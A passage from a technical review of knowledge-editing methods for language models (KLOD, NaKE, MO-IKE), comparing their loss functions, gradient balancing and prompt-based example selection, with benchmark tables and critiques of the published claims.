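| Llama 3, CounterFact | None | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100 | 62.11 |
| | AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 |
| | LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| | KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.63 | 55.20 | 8.13 | 50.05 |
| | KLOD | 99.60 | 68.10 | 29.45 | 50.48 |
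| Llama 3, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.93 | 89.21 | 51.24 | 62.10 |
| | KLOD | 99.89 | 86.85 | 86.47 | 61.42 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.92 | 88.56 | 68.72 | 57.27 |
| | KLOD | 99.92 | 87.92 | 78.50 | 56.80 |

KLOD had much higher locality than LocFT-BF in all four comparisons and almost the same edit success. On CounterFact, its generality was 8.5 points lower on Llama 3 but 12.9 points higher on Qwen2.5. The results for Llama 3 were similar in three training runs with different random seeds.

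The paper calls this sequential editing, but LocFT-BF and KLOD trained on all 3,000 facts together. AlphaEdit added them in batches of 100, which is harder, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs.

The gain in general capability on CounterFact is less certain than the gain in locality. Yang and colleagues reported that LocFT-BF caused almost no loss of capability in Llama 3 on this dataset, but the rerun found a loss of 20 points. Both evaluations used five tests of the same kinds, and the rerun used the published code and settings. The reason for the difference is unclear.

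KLOD also changed many predictions that should have stayed the same. On Llama 3, about 55 per cent of the predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts changed, 12 per cent to a token from the new answer and 43 per cent to something else.

These scores come from teacher forcing, but free generation gave similar results for success and generality. On 500 of the CounterFact edits, KLOD produced the new answer 99.6 per cent of the time for the original prompt and 48.0 per cent for a rewording. LocFT-BF scored 99.8 and 53.0 per cent. The test scored only the text before the first full stop or line break, so it would not detect rambling after that point. It did not measure locality.

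On WikiBigEdit, KLOD's locality was 21 points higher than LocFT-BF's, but its generality was slightly lower, at 93.11 against 96.21. KLOD also kept its lead in locality on much larger sets of ZsRE edits. With 150,000 edits, its locality was around 60 and LocFT-BF's around 30, though KLOD's edit success had fallen to about 90.

### Which part of the loss protects other answers

Removing parts of the loss on Llama 3 shows how much each contributes on CounterFact.

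| Loss | Generality | Locality | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KLOD | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Without $L_{\text{prefix}}$ | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 |
| Without $L_{\text{nt}}$ | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 |
| Hinge only | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 |
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |

As the four-word example suggests, the hinge alone did almost nothing for locality. Most of the protection came from the penalty on the alternatives. Replacing that penalty with an ordinary KL penalty, with no prefix term, gave a locality of 32.90 instead of 41.30. On ZsRE, the two penalties mattered about equally. Locality was 81 or 82 with either one alone and 51 with neither.

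The hinge helped once the penalties were in place. Jeong and colleagues compared it with a version of cross-entropy that stops at the same threshold, adjusting the penalty weights until generality was similar. Locality was 44.75 with the hinge and 37.50 with thresholded cross-entropy. The two can stop at different times on answers with more than one token, because the cross-entropy version averages over tokens. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.73, it would stop even though the second token is below the 0.85 threshold. But only 1.3 per cent of these CounterFact answers have more than one token, so this can't explain much of the gap. The more likely cause is that the gradient of cross-entropy weakens as $p$ rises, while the hinge's gradient stays at full strength up to the threshold.

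Divergence measurements support the same account. For Llama 3, the KL divergence from the original model at the answer positions of CounterFact's locality prompts was 10.14 after LocFT-BF, 4.81 after AlphaEdit and 1.13 after KLOD. On the edit prompts, the divergence among the alternatives was 8.97 with LocFT-BF and 0.15 with KLOD. KLOD trains on this second quantity, so the lower value is expected. The locality prompts are better evidence because KLOD doesn't train on them.

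### A good average can hide a failure

Jeong and colleagues summarise each editor by the arithmetic mean of its four scores, but did not use this mean to choose KLOD's settings. The harmonic means below use the same Llama 3 scores on CounterFact.

| Editor | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.04 | 2.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.25 | 30.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 49.85 | 6.8 |
| KLOD | 63.15 | 57.2 |

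LocFT-BF has a higher arithmetic mean than AlphaEdit and is not very far behind KLOD, even though it changed about 98 per cent of predictions on locality prompts. If its locality fell from 1.87 to zero, its arithmetic mean would drop by less than half a point, but its harmonic mean would drop to zero.

The harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues use for CounterFact would also show the failure, but it doesn't include general capability. Any harmonic mean also exaggerates differences near zero. Doubling LocFT-BF's locality to 3.74 would raise its harmonic mean from 6.8 to 12.5, though the model would still have lost nearly all its locality.

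### Does locality have to cost generality?

On CounterFact, raising KLOD's $\alpha$ from 0.85 to nearly 1 increased Llama 3's generality from 47.37 to 62.35 but reduced its locality from 44.75 to 19.48. Many edits failed when $\alpha$ was below about 0.4.

Adjusting the weight on $L_{\text{nt}}$ gives a better trade-off between locality and generality. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased locality from 35.33 to 47.42 and reduced generality only from 48.23 to 45.07. Raising the prefix weight from 0.5 to 1.5 increased locality by less than a point and reduced generality by about two.

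With $\alpha$ near 1, KLOD had higher generality, locality and general capability than LocFT-BF on Llama 3, so LocFT-BF did not lose locality in exchange for generality, and a better loss function can improve all three. On a separate set of 500 ZsRE edits, raising $\alpha$ from 0.75 to 0.95 increased generality from 85.0 to 89.8 while locality stayed between 88.4 and 88.6. Either generality and locality conflict little on ZsRE, or the conflict doesn't show up in its locality questions, which are mostly unrelated to the edits.

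KLOD's lower generality probably comes partly from how it treats the old answer. In the four-word example, update A leaves Paris as the strongest alternative because $L_{\text{nt}}$ preserves its lead over London and Berlin. Suppose a reworded prompt starts from the same probabilities but gets only half the increase in the log-odds of "Rome". Rome then has probability 0.442 and Paris 0.446, so the model gives the old answer. With a threshold of 0.99, half the increase would take Rome to 0.77. This would explain why generality rises with $\alpha$ and when $L_{\text{nt}}$ is missing. It doesn't explain the result on Qwen2.5, where KLOD had the higher generality.

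KLOD also trains on only one wording of each fact. In the free-generation test by Yang and colleagues, adding five versions of each prompt with random text in front raised LocFT-BF's generality on Llama 3 from 33.2 to 50.9, with almost no change in general capability. They point out that CounterFact's rewordings put irrelevant text before the prompt, so this training closely resembles the test. Running LocFT-BF in a different software library raised generality further, to 71.5, which suggests that generality depends heavily on training details. Neither experiment measured locality.

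An earlier study by Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, measured both. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits with extra versions of each prompt. When they added 20 unedited facts per edit to the training data, likelihood-based locality rose from 38.0 to 72.0 and generality rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.6. The extra facts came from the same dataset as the test, which probably helped. The extra facts also made the model's writing repetitive, and its fluency score fell from 550.7 to 352.0. Adding a small loss on Wikipedia text restored fluency to 609.2 and lowered the harmonic mean of success, generality and locality by less than two points.

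The type of editor also matters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. A version of MEMIT carried new facts over to rewordings much better than constrained fine-tuning did when both preserved unrelated facts about equally well.

Locality and generality may conflict to some extent whatever loss function is used. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that if models store more features than their vectors have dimensions, perfect locality and perfect generality are impossible together beyond a certain number of edits. That limit doesn't explain a generality score as low as 47, however. The results above suggest that much of KLOD's drop in generality comes from its objective and training data. Training on several wordings and leaving the old answer out of $L_{\text{nt}}$ would test this,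 but Jeong and colleagues did not try it.

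## NaKE: treating editing and preservation as two bargainers

NaKE recalculates the balance between editing and preservation at every training step, whereas KLOD fixes the weights of its two penalties at 0.6 and 1.2. In *Editing Is a Bargaining Game*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) take NaKE's rule for setting this balance from a theory of how two parties should share the gains from an agreement.

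### The editor that NaKE builds on

NaKE changes the last stage of UnKE, an editor that Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Everything is Editable* for new facts written as whole passages. UnKE divides the model at an early layer, usually the seventh. Its "key" is the vector this layer produces at the last token of a question, whereas ROME's key is the input vector to a single matrix. The later layers turn UnKE's key into an answer.

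UnKE first leaves all weights alone and searches for a key $k^*$ from which the later layers would produce the new answer. It then trains the whole seventh layer, including its attention part, to output $k^*$ for the edited question. If $f_\theta$ is that layer, the two losses that NaKE takes over are

$$L_e = \sum_j \|f_\theta(\tilde h_j) - k_j^*\|^2, \qquad L_p = \sum_i \|f_\theta(\bar h_i) - k_i\|^2$$

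where $\tilde h_j$ is the layer's input for an edited question, $\bar h_i$ its input for an item in the preservation set, and $k_i$ its original output for that item. A whole layer is not linear, so there is no exact formula for the best update, as there is for MEMIT's similar sum. Both editors have to use gradient descent.

UnKE also has a third loss, which keeps the layer's outputs for the earlier tokens of the edited question unchanged. It adds all three losses with equal weights. In tests on single edits, Deng and colleagues found that removing the preservation loss made little difference, but removing the third loss cut the similarity between the model's answer and the wanted text from 99.6 to 21.2. Preserving some outputs can therefore be necessary for an edit to work, so editing and preservation don't always conflict.

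UnKE is better at editing facts than at preserving unrelated ones. On KEBench, a test set of single facts, it correctly answered 94.3 per cent of questions about the edited facts, while ROME answered 77.9 per cent. But on two tests of unrelated facts, UnKE scored 90.4 and 68.8, lower than ROME's 96.8 and 76.8.

### Conflicting and unequal gradients

Xu and colleagues recorded the gradients $g_e$ and $g_p$ of the two losses while editing with ordinary gradient descent. The cosine between them was often negative, which means the two goals often conflicted. The gradients also differed widely in length. When one gradient is much longer, it largely determines the direction of the sum, so the other goal has little influence.

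Conflict probably depends on which facts the preservation set contains. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) measured the same cosine for a different pair of goals, installing some facts and erasing others, and derived that the gradients conflict when the two sets of facts are similar enough. By the same reasoning, editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower should conflict more with preserving the Louvre's location than with preserving a random sentence.

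### Nash's solution

In a bargaining problem, players must agree on one option from a set, and each option gives each player a payoff. If they don't agree, they get a fixed fallback. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1953 that only one solution meets four conditions:

- The solution is Pareto optimal.
- Swapping the players' roles does not change the solution.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen does not change it.
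- Measuring a player's payoff on a different scale does not change it.

The solution is the option that maximises the product of the players' gains over the fallback. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) applied it to networks that learn several tasks at once. Each task is a player, each option is a direction for the next update, and the fallback is to leave the weights unchanged.

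NaKE has two players, editing and preservation. If the update is $-\eta g$, with a small learning rate $\eta$, each loss falls by about $\eta$ times its payoff:

$$\upsilon_p(g) = g_p^{\top}g, \qquad \upsilon_e(g) = g_e^{\top}g$$

Maximising the product of the payoffs is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so NaKE solves

$$\max_{\|g\|\le\epsilon}\; \log \upsilon_p(g) + \log \upsilon_e(g)$$

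A longer $g$ in the same direction raises both payoffs, so the best $g$ has the maximum length $\epsilon$. At that point the derivative of the objective must be parallel to $g$:

$$\frac{g_p}{g_p^{\top}g} + \frac{g_e}{g_e^{\top}g} = \alpha g, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Up to its length, the solution is therefore $g = \lambda_p g_p + \lambda_e g_e$, where each weight is the reciprocal of that player's payoff. With $G = [g_p, g_e]$ and $\Lambda = (\lambda_p, \lambda_e)^{\top}$, this becomes

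$$G^{\top}G\Lambda = 1/\Lambda$$

where $1/\Lambda$ contains the reciprocal of each entry. At every step, NaKE computes the two gradients, solves this equation for the weights, and changes the layer's weights by $-\eta G\Lambda$.

### Two players get gradients of equal length

With only two players, the equation has a simple solution. Write $c$ for the cosine between the gradients, $a = \lambda_p\|g_p\|$ and $b = \lambda_e\|g_e\|$. The condition becomes

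$$a^2 + abc = 1, \qquad b^2 + abc = 1$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $a^2 = b^2$. Both numbers are positive, so $a = b$ and $a^2(1+c) = 1$. The weights are therefore

$$\lambda_p = \frac{1}{\|g_p\|\sqrt{1+c}}, \qquad \lambda_e = \frac{1}{\|g_e\|\sqrt{1+c}}$$

and the update direction is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c}}\left(\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|} + \frac{g_e}{\|g_e\|}\right)$$

NaKE thus scales the two gradients to equal length and adds them. Navon and colleagues point out this equivalence for two tasks. The factor in front sets only the length of $g$, which is always $\sqrt2$.

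Suppose the preservation gradient has length 1, the editing gradient has length 10, and their cosine is $-0.5$, so their inner product is $-5$. Simply adding the gradients gives a payoff of $1 - 5 = -4$ for preservation and $100 - 5 = 95$ for editing, so preservation gets worse. Bargaining gives payoffs of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ for preservation and $10\sqrt{0.5} \approx 7.1$ for editing, so both improve.

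The next table compares these two rules with PCGrad and MGDA, which *MAdam* (2026) reviews. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. MGDA picks the direction that maximizes the smaller of the two payoffs. All four steps have length $\sqrt2$, so the figures for the plain sum are smaller than those above.

| Rule | Payoff for preservation | Payoff for editing |
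|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.59 | 14.1 |
| PCGrad | 0.12 | 11.6 |
| Bargaining | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| MGDA | 1.16 | 1.16 |

A step of this length gives a goal its maximum payoff when it goes directly against that goal's gradient. The maximum is 1.41 for preservation and 14.1 for editing. Bargaining gives each goal half of its maximum in this example, and in general gives both the same fraction, $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$.

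This fraction is also the cosine between NaKE's step and each gradient. Xu and colleagues' charts show that NaKE's steps align more closely with both gradients than UnKE's do, and that the two goals contribute equally. The formula guarantees equal contributions and a positive cosine with both gradients, so the charts are not separate evidence that the edits are better.

### Results on three models

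Xu and colleagues tested NaKE on GPT-J, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, using false facts from WikiDataCounterfact and recent facts from WikiDataRecent. One of their baselines was NSE, a method related to MEMIT for long series of edits, which Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*. NSE always computes target values from the original model and changes only the weights attached to the most active neurons.

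The table shows the results for the false facts. Three columns measure portability: whether the new fact appears when the question uses another name for the subject, whether related facts change as they should, and whether the model can reason with the new fact. The last two columns measure locality. "Other attributes" covers other facts about the same subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's height. "Other answers" covers relations with several correct answers, such as a person's children, where editing one answer should leave the others unchanged.

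| Model | Editor | Edit success | Other name | Related facts | Reasoning | Other attributes | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | LoRA | 100.0 | 75.2 | 22.2 | 40.3 | 25.7 | 51.4 |
| | UnKE | 99.6 | 86.9 | 17.1 | 36.1 | 51.7 | 40.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.7 | 88.1 | 17.3 | 35.5 | 79.2 | 55.7 |
| | NSE | 99.1 | 90.3 | 17.4 | 36.8 | 73.6 | 51.8 |
| | NaKE | 99.3 | 90.1 | 17.9 | 37.4 | 81.7 | 63.5 |
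| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 100.0 | 91.5 | 31.4 | 46.1 | 71.2 | 50.1 |
| | UnKE | 99.4 | 76.8 | 27.1 | 35.3 | 55.3 | 48.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 75.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| | NSE | 99.0 | 81.3 | 27.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| | NaKE | 99.1 | 85.3 | 28.6 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | LoRA | 100.0 | 78.1 | 24.4 | 44.2 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| | UnKE | 99.7 | 85.8 | 17.1 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 82.4 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 60.8 | 53.9 |
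| | NSE | 99.2 | 87.2 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 73.6 | 51.8 |
| | NaKE | 99.7 | 90.1 | 24.2 | 39.6 | 89.2 | 64.7 |

NaKE had the highest locality on both measures for every model and both test sets, excluding an editor whose edits mostly failed. It scored 25 to 41 points higher than UnKE on other attributes, with almost the same edit success.

Xu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that NaKE is also superior on edit success and portability. LoRA had an edit success of 100 throughout. NaKE never came first on related facts, and it came first on reasoning only once, for Qwen2.5 with recent facts. On GPT-J with recent facts, NaKE scored 26.9 for related facts and 44.5 for reasoning, while LoRA scored 35.2 and 48.6. NSE did slightly better than NaKE on GPT-J when the question used another name for the subject. NaKE had the highest fluency in only one of the six comparisons.

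Some of the baseline figures look like copying errors. NSE's two locality scores are 73.6 ± 1.5 and 51.8 ± 2.2 for both GPT-J and Llama 3 on the false facts, and again for GPT-J on the recent ones. ROME's three portability scores on the false facts are also identical for the two models, including the error margins. Different models are very unlikely to produce such exact matches, so NaKE's lead over NSE is uncertain in at least some comparisons. Its lead over UnKE is more convincing because it is large in all six comparisons.

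The tests almost certainly restored the model after each edit, since ROME, which breaks models after a few hundred edits, had an edit success of 98 or 99 throughout. NSE and AlphaEdit were designed for long series of edits, so this comparison doesn't test their main advantage. Both locality measures also cover only the edited subject, so the results don't show whether an edit affects other subjects, such as the Louvre.

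The main results include no tests of general capability either, and UnKE's own results provide little evidence about it. Llama 2's MMLU score went from 29.78 to 29.68 with single edits, but the unedited score was already so close to chance that the test could hardly detect damage.

### Would fixed weights do as well?

To compare NaKE with fixed weights, Xu and colleagues ran UnKE with $\lambda_e = 1$ and values of $\lambda_p$ from 1 to 10. Preservation improved and editing worsened as $\lambda_p$ rose. They take this as evidence that the gradients conflict and that varying the weights has an advantage over fixing them. But any two competing goals would show such a trade-off, even with the best possible editor.

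The range of fixed weights was also too narrow. A chart of NaKE's weights on Llama 3 shows $\lambda_e$ reaching about 60, while $\lambda_p$ stays at or below about 4. At that peak, preservation had less than a tenth of the weight of editing, whereas the fixed weights always gave preservation at least as much weight as editing.

NaKE's weights are inversely proportional to the gradient lengths, so the editing gradient must have been very short at that point. One likely reason is that the edit had nearly succeeded. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) criticises equal-length scaling in a related method because the scaling treats nearly complete goals the same as goals that still need work.

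A better control would be UnKE with a wide range of fixed weights and a separately tuned learning rate. NaKE changes the length of each step as well as its direction, and shorter steps alone might improve locality. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain sum of losses with standard regularisation matched or beat more complicated multi-task methods.

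Other evidence favours equal-length scaling. Navon and colleagues used it to train one network on two tasks, labelling street scenes and estimating depth. The network's results were on average 6.8 per cent worse than those of two separate networks, compared with 22.6 per cent worse when the losses were simply added. A method that learns a weight for each loss did slightly better, at 5.9 per cent worse.

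NaKE also takes longer than UnKE. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable because editing is rarely urgent, but their chart measures the time in hours per 100 edits, so the difference would matter for a large update. Solving for two weights takes almost no time with the formula above, so the unavoidable extra time comes from computing the gradients separately. Updating the weights less often might help. In a robot-control test with ten tasks, Navon and colleagues recalculated the weights every 100 steps instead of every step. This cut the time per episode from 40.7 to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate from 91 to 87 per cent.

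### Unlearning and other editors

NaKE's method closely follows one for unlearning. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, treat forgetting and preservation as the two players. Their weights are

$$\frac{1}{\|g\|}\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\phi}{\sin^2\phi + \xi}}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients and the tiny constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. Without $\xi$, the square root simplifies to $1/\sqrt{1+c}$, as in NaKE.

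Wu and Harandi tested MUNBa on image models. In one experiment, they used it to make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget one breed of pet. CLIP's accuracy on that breed fell from 52.2 to 2.5 per cent, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a broad test of image recognition, fell only from 60.1 to 59.4. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the breed equally well but reduced ImageNet accuracy to 56.1. After they used MUNBa to remove three breeds, CLIP's accuracy on those breeds was 32.5 per cent. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that MUNBa is slower than some other methods and sometimes fails.

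The fact editor CoRSA, from *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts conflicting gradients, but it does not balance editing against preservation. It trains LoRA's matrices with two losses, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that raises its probability relative to the old answer's. CoRSA applies PCGrad to the two losses' gradients and looks for weights at which small later changes would do little harm.

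On Llama 3.1 8B with CounterFact, CoRSA scored 66.3 on generality, compared with 49.3 for plain LoRA. CoRSA preserved general capability about as well as LoRA did, with MMLU falling from 70.3 before editing to 68.9 for CoRSA and 69.3 for LoRA. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the CounterFact-edited models on a second set of facts, CoRSA lost 23.6 per cent on the earlier facts and LoRA lost 35.7 per cent. This comparison doesn't show how much PCGrad contributed, since CoRSA differs from LoRA in other ways too.

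### Is the result optimal?

Xu and colleagues write that their method "guarantees optimality in preserving prior knowledge while integrating new information". The theory promises something weaker, a Pareto stationary point. At such a point, some weight $w$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$w\,g_p + (1-w)\,g_e = 0$$

so no small step can improve both losses to first order. The condition is local, and a much better model may exist elsewhere.

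The unedited model already meets the condition with $w = 1$, because the preservation gradient is zero there. A model that has learned the new fact perfectly and lost everything else also meets it, because $g_e = 0$. (The zero gradient at the start also makes NaKE's formula for $\lambda_p$ divide by zero, so the first step needs a special rule.)

Even a true Pareto optimum need not be well balanced. Suppose a model has one weight $x$, with a preservation loss of $x^2$ and an editing loss of $(x-1)^2$. Every value from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. If training stops at 0.3, moving to 0.5 would lower the sum of the losses from 0.58 to 0.50, but bargaining gives no reason to make this move because it would worsen preservation. Bargaining therefore does not ensure a fair final result, even though it divides the gains from each step fairly.

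A fixed weighted sum can also reach a Pareto stationary point. At its minimum, $\lambda_pg_p + \lambda_eg_e = 0$, and dividing by $\lambda_p + \lambda_e$ gives the condition above. In the one-weight example, suitable fixed weights can select any value between 0 and 1. Where the Pareto front bends inwards, bargaining might reach compromises that no weighted sum can select, but Xu and colleagues don't show that NaKE does so.

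The proof that bargaining converges also depends on the step size. Navon and colleagues reduce the learning rate as the bargaining weights grow, and they prove convergence to a Pareto optimum only for convex losses. A transformer layer's losses are not convex, and NaKE's published algorithm uses a constant learning rate. Each step therefore has the same length, even when the gradients are almost opposite. At a cosine of $-0.98$, for example, a step gives each goal only 10 per cent of the improvement that a step of that length could have given it.

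### Equal power is a choice

Nash's second condition gives both players equal power. This is reasonable if nothing distinguishes them, but a hospital may care more about keeping a model's medical knowledge than about adding one new fact. Someone correcting a dangerous error may have the opposite priority. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a similar objection to MGDA, which finds a single Pareto-optimal solution without considering the user's preferences.

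Under the fourth condition, multiplying the preservation loss by 1,000 doesn't change the direction of NaKE's update, because NaKE rescales the gradient anyway. MEMIT's users can choose how much weight to give old knowledge, such as that of 15,000 average keys, but NaKE has no such setting.

Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, drop the requirement of equal power for networks that have one main task and several supporting ones. Each player $i$ gets a share $p_i$ of the bargaining power, and the condition becomes

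$$G^{\top}G\Lambda = p/\Lambda$$

In the earlier example, giving preservation 80 per cent of the bargaining power would raise its payoff from 0.71 to 1.01 and lower editing's from 7.1 to 3.5, with the step length unchanged. Shamsian and colleagues' method can also learn the shares during training, by checking which ones improve the main task on unseen data. An editing method could do the same, but someone would first have to decide whether editing or preservation is the main task.

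## MO-IKE: balancing the goals in the prompt instead of the weights

NaKE and most of the editors described so far balance their goals while changing a model's weights. MO-IKE leaves the weights unchanged and balances the same goals by choosing the text that comes before a question. It therefore also works on commercial models that people can use only through an online service.

### Editing with examples

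MO-IKE builds on IKE, which Zheng, Li and colleagues introduced in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023). IKE states the new fact just before the question. This alone tends to make the model give the new answer to other questions too, so IKE first gives up to 32 examples of how to treat a new fact. COPY examples repeat the fact, UPDATE examples reword it, and RETAIN examples give a neighbouring fact that stays the same. The table shows a shortened prompt with invented examples.

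| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| COPY | New Fact: Big Ben is in Oslo. Prompt: Big Ben is in Oslo. |
| UPDATE | New Fact: Big Ben is in Oslo. Prompt: The location of Big Ben is Oslo. |
| RETAIN | New Fact: Big Ben is in Oslo. Prompt: Tower Bridge is in London. |
| The edit and the question | New Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Prompt: The location of the Eiffel Tower is |

The model should continue with "Rome". If the last line ended with "The Louvre is in", it should continue with "Paris". The examples concern other edits, and a search picks those most similar to the current one. A full prompt has 4 COPY, 12 UPDATE and 16 RETAIN examples.

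### How the goals compete inside a prompt

Zheng and colleagues removed each kind of example in turn and tested GPT-J on CounterFact. In this test and the later ones on CounterFact, locality is based on likelihoods. Papers on prompt editing often call it retention.

| Prompt | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
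| All examples | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without COPY | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without UPDATE | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Without RETAIN | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

UPDATE and RETAIN examples have opposite effects. Without UPDATE examples, locality was as high as in the unedited model, but generality fell by 21 points. Without RETAIN examples, locality was much worse than when the prompt contained only the new fact, probably because every remaining example showed the model giving the new answer.

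The examples also compete for space in the prompt. With 4 examples instead of 32, generality fell to 83.5 and locality to 67.5, so a longer prompt can improve both. But long prompts slow the model, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length alone can worsen answers, even when the model finds the relevant information.

Because space in the prompt is limited, the choice of examples matters a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues picked them at random, locality fell from 77.0 to 45.0. *You Only Edit Once* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in sorting questions by type, a task unrelated to editing. The best single change to a four-example prompt raised accuracy by 17 points for one model and 26 for another. Finding that change required knowing the correct answers, so these figures show what an ideal selection method could gain.

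### DR-IKE: a reward for edit success alone

*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes DR-IKE, a method that trains a program to select the examples. DR-IKE keeps the COPY and UPDATE examples fixed and chooses among 16 RETAIN examples. A small language model called BERT, with a trainable final layer, scores each candidate. DR-IKE then adds candidates one at a time, highest score first, and asks the frozen model the edited question after each addition.

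DR-IKE uses reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to high rewards. The reward is $+1$ if the model gives the new answer and $-1$ if it doesn't. An example must also reach a minimum score to be included. If an added example turns a correct answer into a wrong one, DR-IKE raises this minimum, and it never lowers it.

This reward does not measure whether other facts are protected. It does not increase when a RETAIN example keeps the Louvre in Paris, but it decreases if that example also makes the model put the Eiffel Tower back in Paris. DR-IKE therefore learned to discard most of the RETAIN examples, keeping an average of 3 out of 16 on Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with IKE, edit success on that model rose from 76 to 89 and generality from 67 to 81, but locality fell from 76 to 66. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model, locality fell from 57 to 46.

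When Nafee and colleagues ranked the RETAIN examples and kept only the top half, Llama scored 86 on edit success, 71 on generality and 78 on locality, all at least slightly better than with IKE. The loss of locality came from discarding more than half of the examples, which the reward encouraged whenever it helped the edit. On ZsRE and WikiDataCounterfact, however, DR-IKE's locality was a point or two higher than IKE's.

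### MO-IKE's decisions and reward

In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues added the missing goals to the reward and let the selection program choose all three kinds of example. Their method, MO-IKE, builds a prompt through a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the edited question and the examples chosen so far. Each action $a$ either adds one of the remaining examples or ends the selection, so MO-IKE determines the number, mix and order of the examples.

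BERT turns the state and each possible action into vectors, which two trainable matrices then adjust to give $v_s$ and $v_a$. The probability of an action is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(v_s^{\top}v_a)}{\sum_{b}\exp(v_s^{\top}v_b)}$$

where the sum runs over all available actions. Stopping has its own learned vector, so it competes with the examples on equal terms.

When the prompt is complete, the frozen model uses it to answer the edited question, a rewording of it and a question about a neighbouring fact. Let $E$, $G$ and $L$ equal 1 if the respective answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

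$$r = E - \lambda_G(1-G) - \lambda_L(1-L)$$

Wang and colleagues set both penalty weights to 1, which simplifies the reward to $E + G + L - 2$. All three goals therefore count equally, although they describe edit success as the main objective and the other two as constraints. For example, a prompt that fails only on the edit gets the same reward as one that fails only on the neighbouring fact.

One of the paper's examples changes the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. The edit should not affect a neighbouring fact, that Vladimir Smirnov speaks Russian. With a prompt containing only COPY and UPDATE examples, the model answered "French" for both men. With a mixture that included RETAIN examples, it answered correctly for both. Assuming that both prompts also pass the rewording test, their rewards are as follows.

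| Prompt | $E$ | $G$ | $L$ | MO-IKE's reward | DR-IKE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without RETAIN | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$ | $+1$ |
| With RETAIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ | $+1$ |

DR-IKE's reward can't distinguish the two prompts, while MO-IKE's favours the second.

### Learning from groups of prompts

MO-IKE learns by comparing prompts for the same edit, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training fact, it builds eight prompts, tests them all and calculates an advantage for each:

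$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of the eight prompts include RETAIN examples and get a reward of 1, while the other six leave them out and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for the first two prompts and $-0.58$ for the other six. Training makes the choices behind the two better prompts more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how much the probabilities can change at once. If all eight prompts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about which choices were better.

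Wang and colleagues trained MO-IKE on 300 facts in three passes. This requires 7,200 prompts, each tested with several questions, so training could be expensive on a commercial model with usage fees.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

The table shows CounterFact results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
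|---|---|---|---|
| DR-IKE | 87.1 | 79.1 | 41.0 |
| MO-IKE | 91.1 | 77.7 | 63.4 |

MO-IKE gained 22 points of locality and 4 points of edit success, and lost a little generality. The next table shows results from single runs and also includes IKE and a second model, Mistral 7B.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
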